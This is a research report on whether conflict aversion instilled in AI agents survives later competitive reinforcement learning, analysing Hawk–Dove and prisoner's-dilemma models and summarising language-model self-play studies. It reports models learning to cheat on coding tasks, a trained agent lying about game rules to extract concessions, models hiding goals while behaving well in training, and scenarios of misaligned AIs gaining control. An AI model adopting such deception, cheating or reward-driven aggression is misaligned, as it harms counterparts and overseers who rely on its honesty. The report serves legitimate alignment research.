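# Does conflict aversion in AI systems survive later competitive reinforcement learning?

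## What conflict aversion is and why later training might remove it

Conflict aversion in an AI system is a disposition to avoid conflict that leaves all parties worse off than an agreement they could have reached, even if avoiding it somewhat sets back the system's other aims. Such conflict can happen when talks break down or one side carries out a threat. Interest in the trait comes mostly from researchers who expect AI agents to bargain with people and with one another, and who think some of those agents may end up with goals that nobody intended. They argue that an agent with unintended goals would do less damage if it at least disliked this kind of conflict.

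Developers build these systems in stages, though, and later stages can reward an agent for winning negotiations, beating other agents or finishing a task whatever the consequences. Those rewards might gradually remove the agent's conflict aversion. How quickly this happens may depend on whether the agent values avoiding conflict or merely follows a rule that tends to make it do so.

### One dispute, several dispositions

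Two companies, A and B, have jointly earned $1,000, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate the split. B's agent offers A $400 and threatens to sue if A refuses. A lawsuit would use up most of the money and leave each company with $200. A's agent can take the offer or hold out for $600. Suppose that holding out works 60% of the time and otherwise ends in court. Holding out then brings in 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 200 = $440 on average, which is $40 more than the offer, so an agent that only maximizes expected money holds out.

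If A's agent also counts a lawsuit as bad in itself, as if it meant losing another *c* dollars, then holding out is worth 440 − 0.4*c* dollars, and the agent settles once *c* is above 100. *c* measures how conflict-averse the agent is.

Unlike a submissive agent, a conflict-averse agent refuses a settlement worth less than holding out. With *c* at $150, holding out is worth $380, so it accepts $400 but refuses $100 at the same odds. A submissive agent accepts either offer, because it gives in to the threat whatever the terms.

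Risk aversion is harder to distinguish from conflict aversion. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a risk-averse system in its proposal *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) as one for which each extra dollar matters less than the last, so that it prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models towards one version of this, with utility *u*(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*) for *x* dollars. Under this formula, A's gamble is worth only as much as a sure $289, so the agent settles. But suppose an insurer guarantees A $400 if the case goes to court. Holding out can no longer leave A with less than B's offer, so an agent that is only risk-averse holds out. A conflict-averse agent with *c* above $300 still settles, because the lawsuit would still take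 place.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that works on preventing extreme suffering from advanced AI, studies harmful traits in AI systems, including spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. If A's agent counted every dollar B received as a loss of 50 cents, the advantage of holding out would grow from $40 to $180. Removing the spite would bring the advantage back to $40, but the agent would still risk the lawsuit, so an agent without spite can also lack conflict aversion.

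Cooperativeness concerns whether A did its share of the earlier work that earned the $1,000. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5% to 71.5%. When bargaining with each other, the models demanded shares between 0.32 and 0.51, regardless of how cooperative they were. A model that becomes less cooperative in training does not necessarily become more willing to let talks collapse, so evidence about one trait is only indirect evidence about the other.

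### A value or a decision procedure

The number *c* describes a value, meaning something the system cares about for its own sake and weighs against other things in both new and familiar situations. A decision procedure is a rule the system applies when it recognises a certain kind of situation, such as "if the other side threatens to sue, accept its offer". Either would lead A's agent to take the $400.

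The two behave differently when the stakes or circumstances change. The rule also applies to an offer of $100. It does not apply if B's agent never mentions a court and instead starts cutting A off from a supplier they share, whereas an agent that valued avoiding conflict would recognise this as the same ruinous fight. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* uses a similar criterion, under which a system has a preference for a consequence if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones outside its training, it chooses actions it believes will make that consequence more likely.

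Dhoot and colleagues ran a test of this kind for risk aversion. They compared models trained on a written description of a risk-averse character with models trained on worked answers in the benchmark's own format, a menu of options with stated odds. Then they changed the format, for instance by placing the decision inside a larger task or replacing the odds with words like "likely". On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the benchmark-trained versions. When there was no menu, the menu-trained models often answered in their old template and put the whole budget on the gamble, as would be expected if they had learned a procedure. On two Gemma models, however, the benchmark-trained versions did as well as the character-trained ones or better.

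In the same experiment, some versions of the character description stated an identity ("I am risk-averse") and others gave conditional instructions beginning with "Whenever". Identity statements worked better on all four models. Dhoot and colleagues report no later RL, so this result concerns only how well the trait took hold. The wording of a training document also does not establish what form the trait takes inside the model.

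An agent may also avoid conflict only because doing so benefits it. Affonso looked at the last round of a ten-round game, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine and then dropped to zero. Affonso reads the Claude result as cooperation for its own sake but allows that the model may not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game.

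A single observation rarely shows whether a model values restraint or holds back out of habit. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline, holding back while its rivals escalated. Under a deadline, it won three quarters of its games and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. It may have valued restraint but cared more about avoiding certain defeat, or its restraint may have been a habit that the deadline scenarios did not trigger. An experimenter would have to vary the stakes and the framing separately to distinguish these explanations.

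### The case for it as a fallback

Conflict aversion is a fallback aim in case alignment fails. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), asks which properties we would prefer AIs to have if developers fail to align them and they gain power anyway. One answer is properties that help them deal better with others of comparable strength. There may be a period when misaligned AIs have a credible chance of taking control and humanity still has a chance of stopping them, and both would then be better off settling than fighting. Finnveden also points out that training AIs to accept human correction could prove very hard even if training them not to be spiteful does not. Mia Taylor's notes in Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* list preferences that would make compromise easier, including risk aversion, a liking for cooperation and flexibility about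 what counts as a fair outcome.

This assumes that developers could make a system conflict-averse even if they failed to give it the right goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preferences because it expects them to be more persistent than the rest of an agent's behaviour, since agents generally work to preserve them. It is not confident that the approach will succeed.

Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, a talk about work done at the same charity, offers four reasons why a partly successful intervention might stick, and calls them "super theoretical". They concern a model that behaves well in training only to protect some hidden goal:

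- Many different hidden goals would produce the same good behaviour, so training leaves the exact goal open and a nudge could shift it.
- The model probably uses much of the same machinery for its real aims and for its pretence, and training acts on whatever the two share.
- Some goals are compatible. A system that wants paperclips can make red ones and satisfy someone who wants red things.
- Lying about preferences is costly and risky when researchers are looking for lies, so the model may hide only some of them and leave the rest open to change.

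The first two reasons also suggest that later training could remove conflict aversion. If a nudge can shift a loosely fixed goal early in training, a later nudge can shift it back.

### How a later stage could undo it

A modern language model is first pretrained to predict a vast body of text. Developers then typically apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries out responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This training changes the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action in each situation. "Later training" here means any stage after the one that instilled the disposition.

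Suppose a developer has given A's agent a *c* of $150 and now runs RL on contract disputes, with the money won as the reward. Settling earns 400. Holding out earns 440 on average, and the reward contains no entry for the lawsuit as such. Each time the agent happens to hold out, the average result is a little better, and training makes holding out a little more likely. (Tougher opponents can reverse this, which the Hawk–Dove game makes exact.)

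Many developers add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. If that starting point is the conflict-averse model, the penalty slows the change and may outweigh a small gain in reward. But it discourages any departure from the starting point, with no special protection for conflict aversion, and it acts only on the situations that come up in training.

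Later training could reduce conflict aversion in two ways. Erosion weakens it in general, so A's agent also becomes quicker to escalate a border dispute or a quarrel between colleagues. Narrowing removes it only from situations like those in the later training (here, contract talks under threat of a lawsuit). A developer who tested only contract talks could not tell which had happened.

There are theoretical reasons to expect competitive training to weaken conflict aversion. Taylor's notes for Forethought suggest that a model is most likely to lose the values it was often rewarded for violating during training, and in competitive training conflict aversion could easily be one of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that selecting agents by relative performance could make them spiteful, because harming a rival directly improves an agent's standing.

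What a model learns early may, however, shape how later training affects it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could acquire different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. But that fine-tuning was compatible with either set of values. Early conflict aversion would face a harder test if later training rewarded the opposite behaviour. It would also have little effect on the result if training is only weakly path-dependent, meaning that the final objective and the network's inductive biases determine the outcome.

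### Competition between companies

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) discuss a related worry about AI character in general, meaning a system's stable behavioural dispositions. They describe the main objection to working on character as the claim that competition will undo its effects: profit, user satisfaction and military advantage will push companies towards a narrow range of characters, or towards letting customers choose their own. Human instructions will constrain whatever variation remains, and users who dislike a model's scruples can often get round them by rewording requests, splitting up the task or fine-tuning.

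They accept that this narrows the options considerably and reply that it does not close them:

- The constraints are loose. Companies with quite different cultures survive, only a handful may lead at the crucial time, and people often hand over tasks without a fully formed idea of what they want.
- Some changes cost almost nothing and matter a great deal in rare situations. Constitutional crises are so infrequent that the market hardly shapes how an AI behaves in one.
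- Early choices influence later pressures. A public used to AI systems with ethical commitments may come to demand them.
- Companies and governments could agree in advance on the behaviour that powerful actors will insist on anyway, instead of leaving it to a scramble.

MacAskill and Davidson write about pressure on companies, which determines what a company chooses to train. This report is about pressure from the reward signal, which acts on the model even when the company wants to keep it averse to conflict. Their replies apply only partly to this second kind of pressure. Like pressure on companies, a reward leaves much behaviour undetermined, and no reward acts directly on a catastrophic standoff between powerful AIs, because such standoffs are rarer in training than constitutional crises are in politics. But a model that has learned to hold out in many small disputes may also hold out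 in a catastrophic one. Path dependence must also work differently here, because public expectations have no effect inside a training run. Agreement in advance helps only if it changes what developers reward.

### What nobody has tested

No experiment published by December 2026 appears to instil conflict aversion in an AI system and then put that system through competitive RL. The closest is in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), which trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution and then used RL to reward breaking it. One arm rewarded answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, against 82% for the original model after the same training, and by the end the gap had almost closed. In another arm the models learned to cheat on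 coding tasks, but on text tasks unlike those in the training they still cheated about half as often as the original model, which looks like narrowing. The constitution's preference for American companies often faded even when the later RL did not oppose it, which is closer to erosion. Constitutions that grounded their rules in a value did about as well as those with bare rules. The study used one model, trained once on each constitution, and did not involve bargaining or an opponent.

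Two other studies tested whether trained behavior withstands later pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), RL on beneficial traits made a model more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the same model without that RL. The harmful fine-tuning did not involve competition. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained a model to cooperate in one game and found that it behaved very differently from an untrained copy in another game when both were instructed to exploit the other players. Those instructions were given only in prompts, without further training.

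The evidence therefore has to come from cases that each test one part of the question. Some show whether reward makes an agent that tends to yield do so more or less, and what language models learn when they train against each other or are rewarded for winning negotiations. Others show how far a change in behaviour spreads, whether from one contest to unrelated behaviour or from training on tasks that have no opponent. The rest concern how well a disposition lasts. They include agents that keep an earlier goal during a second round of training, surrogate goals (a bargaining procedure meant to draw threats away from what an agent cares about), and attempts to teach models the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct itself.

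## How reward acts on a conflict-averse agent in the Hawk–Dove game

In the contract dispute, holding out paid $40 more than settling because B's agent gave way 60% of the time. If B's agent had given way less than half the time, the same reward would have trained A's agent to settle. The Hawk–Dove game, a model of two players contesting one prize, lets us calculate exactly how the better choice depends on the opponent. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that he came up with the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when talk of hawks and doves was popular.

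### When aggression pays

Two players compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses Hawk, which means fighting for the prize if necessary, or Dove, which means giving way to a Hawk. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get *V*/2 each on average. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering a cost *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* uses these standard payoffs.

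If the partner plays Hawk with probability *p*, the two actions earn on average:

- Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
- Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives Hawk's advantage over Dove, (*V* − *pC*)/2. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, the payoffs to the agent are:

| | Partner plays Hawk | Partner plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Agent plays Dove | 0 | 2 |

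Hawk's advantage is then 2 − 5*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.4. Hawk earns 2 more per encounter than Dove against a partner that never fights and 3 less against one that always fights, so RL rewards aggression against timid partners and restraint against aggressive ones.

In this simple model, the players meet once, cannot talk and have only two actions. They cannot make offers, build a reputation or walk away, and walking away matters a good deal in negotiation.

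When many agents start out playing Dove, meet at random and learn from the results, Hawk earns more than Dove until it makes up 40% of play, at which point the two actions earn the same. If Hawk's share of play is *p*, two Hawks meet in a fraction *p*² of encounters. Each fight lowers the pair's combined payoff by *C*, so the average payoff per agent is 2 − 5*p*². This average falls from 2 to 1.2 as Hawk spreads, even though every agent that switched to Hawk earned more by switching. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, tends towards the same mixture because the agent's opponents become more aggressive as it does. The agent still ends up playing Dove 60% of the time, but it no longer gives up any reward to avoid a fight, so it has lost its conflict aversion.

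If *C* is smaller than *V*, Hawk gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. With *C* = 3, everyone ends up playing Hawk and earning 0.5, although each would earn 2 if all played Dove. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known of the social dilemmas in which researchers have trained language models against each other.

### What a KL penalty can hold back

With a KL penalty, the agent maximizes its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from its starting policy. The best policy under this objective gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

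π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β),

where π₀(*a*) is the action's starting probability and *r*(*a*) its average reward. With two actions, the formula has a simple reading in terms of odds. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that training multiplies the starting odds of Hawk by exp(Hawk's advantage/β).

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of playing Hawk after earlier training and now trains against a partner that always plays Dove. Hawk's advantage is 2. With β = 2, the odds of Hawk grow by a factor of 2.7 and its probability rises to about 3%. With β = 0.5, the factor is 55 and the probability reaches 36%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 485 million and the agent plays Hawk nearly every time.

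Making the agent more reluctant to play Hawk at the start helps only if the penalty is fairly strong. To finish with a 1% chance of playing Hawk, the agent would have to start with a chance of about 1 in 5,400 when the penalty strength β is 0.5, and about 1 in 48 billion when β is 0.1.

If the partner is instead a copy that changes along with the agent, Hawk earns less reward as its probability rises, and the same three penalties leave that probability at about 3%, 13% and 32%. All these figures are for training that runs until the policy stops changing. A shorter run would move the policy less.

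### A cost of fighting compared with a rule

So far, the agent's conflict aversion has meant only that it starts with a low probability of playing Hawk. That low probability could come from a value or from a decision procedure, and the agent gives up a different amount of reward in each case.

One agent has a value that makes it count every fight as an extra loss of *k* = 5, just as A's agent counted a lawsuit as an extra loss of *c* dollars. By its own count, Hawk's advantage is 2 − 5*p* − 5*p* = 2 − 10*p*, so the agent switches from Hawk to Dove once *p* passes 0.2. Another agent follows the rule "always play Dove". The table compares the reward each agent gives up.

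| Partner's chance of Hawk (*p*) | Hawk's advantage in reward | Agent with the value plays | Reward it gives up | Reward the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Hawk | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | Hawk | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Dove | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Dove | 0 | 0 |

The value reduces reward only when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.4, whereas the rule reduces it at every *p* below 0.4. If *p* were uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 in training, an agent would lose an average of 0.4 per encounter with the rule and 0.1 with the value. Removing the value would therefore increase reward less than removing the rule, so in this model training puts less pressure on the value.

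A conflict-averse agent escapes the pressure from reward by bullying Doves, partners that always give way. No fight happens against a Dove, so an agent that dislikes only fights has no reason to hold back and takes the whole prize. Concern for the partner would not necessarily stop it, because bullying transfers the prize without destroying any of it, and an agent that cared equally about both payoffs would be indifferent. A developer who also wants the agent to leave Doves a share would have to instil another preference, such as one for fair divisions.

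The value's advantage over the rule also shrinks as the value gets stronger. With *k* = 20, the agent switches to Dove once *p* passes 0.08, and it can give up as much as 1.6 per encounter. The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of *p*. If it expects a partner to fight 30% of the time and the true figure is 10%, it plays Dove and gives up 1.5, as the rule would.

If every agent had *k* = 5, the population would settle at a Hawk share of 0.2 and earn an average of 1.8 per encounter, compared with 1.2 in a population without the value. RL that rewards each agent for its own results would still reinforce losing the value, because a single agent that lost it in this population would earn 1 more per encounter by playing Hawk than by playing Dove.

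### Dispositions that training never calls on

Against a partner that always plays Dove, an agent with *k* = 5 and an agent with no conflict aversion both play Hawk. They earn the same reward, so the reward creates no direct pressure to change *k*. Conflict aversion could still show up in a later test with tougher partners.

The AI safety group Geodesic modelled this situation in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. The modelled AI has several possible motives, two of which lead to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Training favours whichever of the two was more common at the start, because the AI samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. As a result, runs that look identical during training behave differently outside it. This is a reason to instil conflict aversion before competitive training begins, provided that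 the aversion rarely lowers the AI's reward during that training. Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

Reward also has no direct effect on behaviour in situations that never come up in training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a policy that was a table, with a separate set of action probabilities for each of 512 prompts. Each update changed only the entries for the prompts in the current batch. If an AI agent worked like this, RL on contract talks would not change its behaviour in a military standoff. Language models, however, use the same parameters for every situation, so an update made for one can alter behaviour in another. The Hawk–Dove model does not predict how far such changes spread.

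Actions that the agent never tries are a separate case. Soubki and colleagues describe them with the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait visible in a model's outputs, the change in its average level after one training step is

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*),

where *s* measures how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. If no output shows the trait, *s* never varies and the covariance is zero. An agent that never plays Hawk therefore never finds out that Hawk would have paid.

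Training can reinforce a rare action slowly at first, then faster as the action becomes more common. In Geodesic's model, the push on an action is proportional to its probability times how much better it does than the agent's current average. Against a partner that always plays Dove, the push on Hawk is 2*h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the agent's probability of playing it. The push is about 0.02 when *h* is 1% and 0.5 when *h* is 50%, a 25-fold increase. Many RL methods also learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. With eight attempts and a 1% chance of Hawk, 92% of groups contain no Hawk, so the agent learns nothing about it from them. A developer who checked the agent early could see almost no change and wrongly conclude that its restraint would last.

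Geodesic gives a similar example in which a model can do a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always succeeds. A model that starts out unlikely to cheat first learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it learns to cheat. The example has no KL penalty, and without one, a low starting probability delays the higher-reward action but doesn't prevent it.

Under the Price equation, a trait can also change when the reward does not depend on it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, some runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in tests (one run in three at 50%, two in three at 75% and 90%). When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions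 had almost no effect by the end of training. Conflict aversion could similarly fade if cautious responses happened to score worse for an unrelated reason, or grow if they scored better.

The equation accounts for changes after they happen but does not predict them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

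### What evolutionary models add

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons so often fight in harmless ways. They simulated contests between five strategies, with 60 points for winning, −100 for a serious injury and a 10% chance of injury from each dangerous attack. "Hawk" always attacked. "Mouse", a close relative of Dove, never attacked and fled when attacked. "Retaliator" fought harmlessly until attacked, then hit back.

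Neither a population of Mice nor a population of Hawks was stable, because the other strategy scored higher in each. A Hawk among Mice averaged 80 points to a Mouse's 29, and a Mouse among Hawks averaged 19.5 to a Hawk's −19.5. Retaliator was an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning roughly that once most of a population uses it, no rare alternative does better. A Hawk among Retaliators averaged −18.1, while the Retaliators averaged 29 with each other. But if each attack had carried a 90% chance of serious injury, striking first would have been an advantage and Hawk would have been stable.

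Suppose *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, and the partner plays Dove against Dove but retaliates against Hawk by playing Hawk with probability *r*. The agent earns 2 from Dove and, on average, 4 − 7*r* from Hawk, so Hawk earns more only if *r* is below 2/7, or about 29%. Training partners that reliably retaliate would therefore support an agent's restraint, even if they never started a fight. They would also make restraint the highest-reward choice, so an agent could learn it without valuing it.

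In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) study how selection acts on preferences through the results they produce. They prove that in almost every game of the kind they study, some departure from caring only about actual payoff is beneficial and is not eliminated by selection. A slight bias moves a player only slightly away from its best action, which barely lowers its payoff. But if opponents can see the bias, they change their own behaviour, and that can affect the player's payoff much more.

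The theorem does not determine which bias reward favours. Heifetz and colleagues note that where a little of either altruism or spite helps, a little of the other hurts. In Hawk–Dove, a visible taste for fighting can be very profitable. If an agent gets enough satisfaction from a fight to outweigh its expected loss of 3, it will always play Hawk. An opponent that knows this does better to play Dove, so the agent collects 4 every time without fighting. An agent known to always play Dove collects nothing, because its opponent does better to play Hawk. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns for this reason that training on many games like Hawk–Dove could favour spite as a commitment device, a trait that makes threats believable.

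This result applies to RL only within limits. The main theorem assumes that players can choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's preferences, so it does not formally cover a game with two actions. Heifetz and colleagues show in one example that biases can survive when players see preferences imperfectly. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points to work by Dekel and colleagues in which selection does not favor caring about others' payoffs if nobody can observe it. For a bias to help in RL, the opponent must also react while the agent is still collecting reward. Against a fixed opponent that cannot react, any bias that changes the agent's choice of action can only lower its reward.

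Selection on relative payoff can favour aggression even when players cannot see each other's preferences. *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) models two equal groups that fight over a prize. Selection compares each member's payoff with everyone else's, so hurting a rival is an advantage. With two members in each group, the stable level of fighting effort is a third higher than self-interested players would choose. Either spite or altruism towards one's own side can sustain that effort alone, with a weight of −1/6 on a rival's gain or 1/3 on a partner's. Both weights move closer to zero as groups grow, and with five members in each group the weight for spite alone is −1/45.

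Suppose a developer rewards an agent with its own payoff minus its partner's. Two Hawks then score 0 on average, because the expected harm from fighting is the same for both and cancels out. Hawk scores 4 against Dove, and Dove scores −4 against Hawk. Hawk therefore scores 4 more than Dove would whatever the partner does, so the agent no longer learns restraint, even from constant fighting. This effect arises when the reward depends on beating the opponent. Comparing an agent's own attempts with each other, as common RL methods do, does not produce it.

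Hammond and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, where they suggest it is plausible that evolution gave humans conflict-prone dispositions such as vengefulness, aggression and spite, and that competitive training could do the same to AI systems. They think the risk arises mainly when developers select systems for outperforming others, or when the systems' objectives are directly opposed, as when several agents try to control one limited resource.

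This is a hypothesis. Hammond and colleagues consider it largely unanswered whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more conflict-prone than rewarding absolute performance, and whether such effects persist after fine-tuning. If these effects do persist, developers could not rely on adding conflict aversion after competitive training, but adding it beforehand exposes it to the pressures described above.

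## Language models trained against each other in social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models against each other in the prisoner's dilemma and two related games. Hawk–Dove becomes the prisoner's dilemma when fights do little harm. In the simplest game, every model initially earned more than greedy players would. By the end of training, every model played greedily in every game, and pairs of them earned much less than cooperative pairs could have.

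Much smaller systems had also learned to defect. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) traces the finding to Sandholm and Crites (1996), whose simple learning agents ended up always defecting, and to Foerster and colleagues (2018), who got the same result with policy-gradient methods, the family of RL methods that developers now use on language models. Those agents had no prior training, whereas language models have already absorbed human norms when RL begins. Piche and colleagues wanted to know whether those norms would keep language models from learning to defect.

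### The three games

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds, and the players see what happened in earlier rounds.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects in every round. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this game, so Piche and colleagues removed its name and relabelled the actions A and B.

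In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. In every round one category is worth more to the first player, another is worth more to the second, and the third is worth the same to both. Each player states how many hats, books and balls it wants. A player that claims *p* items of a category when its partner claims *q* receives 10*p*/max(10, *p* + *q*) of them. If both claim all ten hats, each gets five.

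Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, and each draws rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither player sees the other's hand at first, so each sends a message before both state their claims to the coins. They then see each other's hands, which exposes any lie. A pair earns the most by telling the truth and giving all the coins to the player with the winning hand. Since each player wins about half the draws, both earn about the same over time.

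The table shows the average points per round in each game. The prisoner's dilemma figures and the 127.5 for two cooperators in Split No-Comm come from the games' rules.

| | Both greedy | Both cooperative | Cooperator facing a greedy agent | Greedy agent facing a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |

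In any single round, defecting earns more than cooperating against either kind of partner, but over ten rounds it may not. In the prisoner's dilemma, against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, an agent that always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while one that always cooperates earns 30.

### The drift to greed

Piche and colleagues trained small models from three families, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, by self-play. They used a version of GRPO, an RL method that compares several attempts at the same task. The games in a group start from the same random seed, so the item values or hands match and any difference in score comes from how the agents played. Each player is scored only on its own points. Its advantage in a round is the points it earns from that round onwards minus the average from the other games in the group. Training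 reinforces what the player wrote in that round if the advantage is positive and discourages it if the advantage is negative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with rewards above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In the two harder games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play and then collapsed. The Llama and Gemma models scored poorly in those games from the start and went straight to greedy play, so training had little cooperation to remove.

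In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to claim all ten of every item, even items worth 1 point to them and 10 to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins. When a player with the losing hand does this, it gains only 5 points and its partner loses 50.

Mutual defection is hard to escape in self-play. An untrained partner seldom retaliates consistently, so defecting earns more reward and training reinforces it. Once both copies defect, an agent that cooperates alone loses points. Ordinary RL treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment and doesn't reward an agent for changing how its partner will play later in training.

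Training also did little to keep the models near their starting point, since the KL penalty had a weight of zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.001 in the other games. In Split No-Comm, greed earns 14.2 more points per round against either kind of partner, or 0.142 on the scale used in training. As a rough guide, under the formula from the Hawk–Dove analysis, this gain would multiply the odds of greed by e^142. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a much stronger penalty could have preserved some cooperation. The Split No-Comm prompt also instructed each model to maximize its total points, so cooperating would have meant going against the instructions as well as the reward.

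Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same drift with a different model and RL algorithm. They trained pairs of Gemma-2-2B agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents often cooperated at first, but all five runs ended in mutual defection, with each agent scoring 1 point per round.

### What happens to a partner that always cooperates

Piche and colleagues trained cooperative agents for Trust-and-Split by rewarding each player with the sum of both players' points. These agents earned 49.9 points each when paired with each other, almost the maximum of 50. Against a greedy agent they earned 17.5, well below the 27.5 that a greedy agent earns against another greedy agent. An honest cooperator that claimed every coin when it held the winning hand would have averaged 25 against the greedy agent, so the trained cooperators probably gave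 coins away even in some rounds when they held the winning hand and so valued the coins more.

The greedy agent earned 50.6 when paired with a cooperator, barely more than the 49.9 that another cooperator would have earned. Its partner lost about two thirds of its income, but a developer who looked only at an agent's own score would hardly notice the difference.

Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, which they kept fixed and ran at low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent did badly for about 50 training steps, then began to win by a growing margin. One of its methods was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would state that scissors beat rock, conclude that the coins were worth more to itself and ask GPT-OSS-120B to claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B spent its reasoning on the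 arithmetic and accepted. In a single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, the Qwen agent also began to win after about 150 steps.

The agents trained by self-play had not learned this lie. Their partners claimed every coin regardless of what anyone said, so lying would have gained the agents nothing. It helped only against a partner that conceded when given a good enough reason. A conflict-averse agent would also concede in some circumstances, and an opponent that trains against it can search for false claims that get it to concede.

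### How Advantage Alignment works

To prevent the drift to greed, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that Duque and colleagues designed for small neural networks. It is one of several opponent-shaping methods, in which an agent accounts for its partner's learning. The original method, LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues, simulates the partner's next training update and works out how to influence it. The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

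Duque and colleagues avoid the simulation by assuming that the partner learns to maximize its own reward and more often chooses actions with higher expected returns (with probability proportional to an exponential of the expected return). An agent can then steer its partner by changing the returns of the partner's actions. Duque and colleagues use these assumptions to derive an extra term for the ordinary training signal.

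Write *A*₁(*t*) for the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *A*₂(*t*) for its partner's. Ordinary RL reinforces the agent's action in round *t* in proportion to *A*₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

*A*₁(*t*) + *w* γ *A*₂(*t*) × [γ *A*₁(*t* − 1) + γ² *A*₁(*t* − 2) + …],

where *w* sets the strength of the new term and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes recent rounds count for more. The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, and *A*₂(*t*) measures how well the current round is going for the partner.

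If things have gone well for the agent, the bracket is positive and the new term reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, the bracket is negative and the term reinforces actions that hurt the partner. Over many games, the agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

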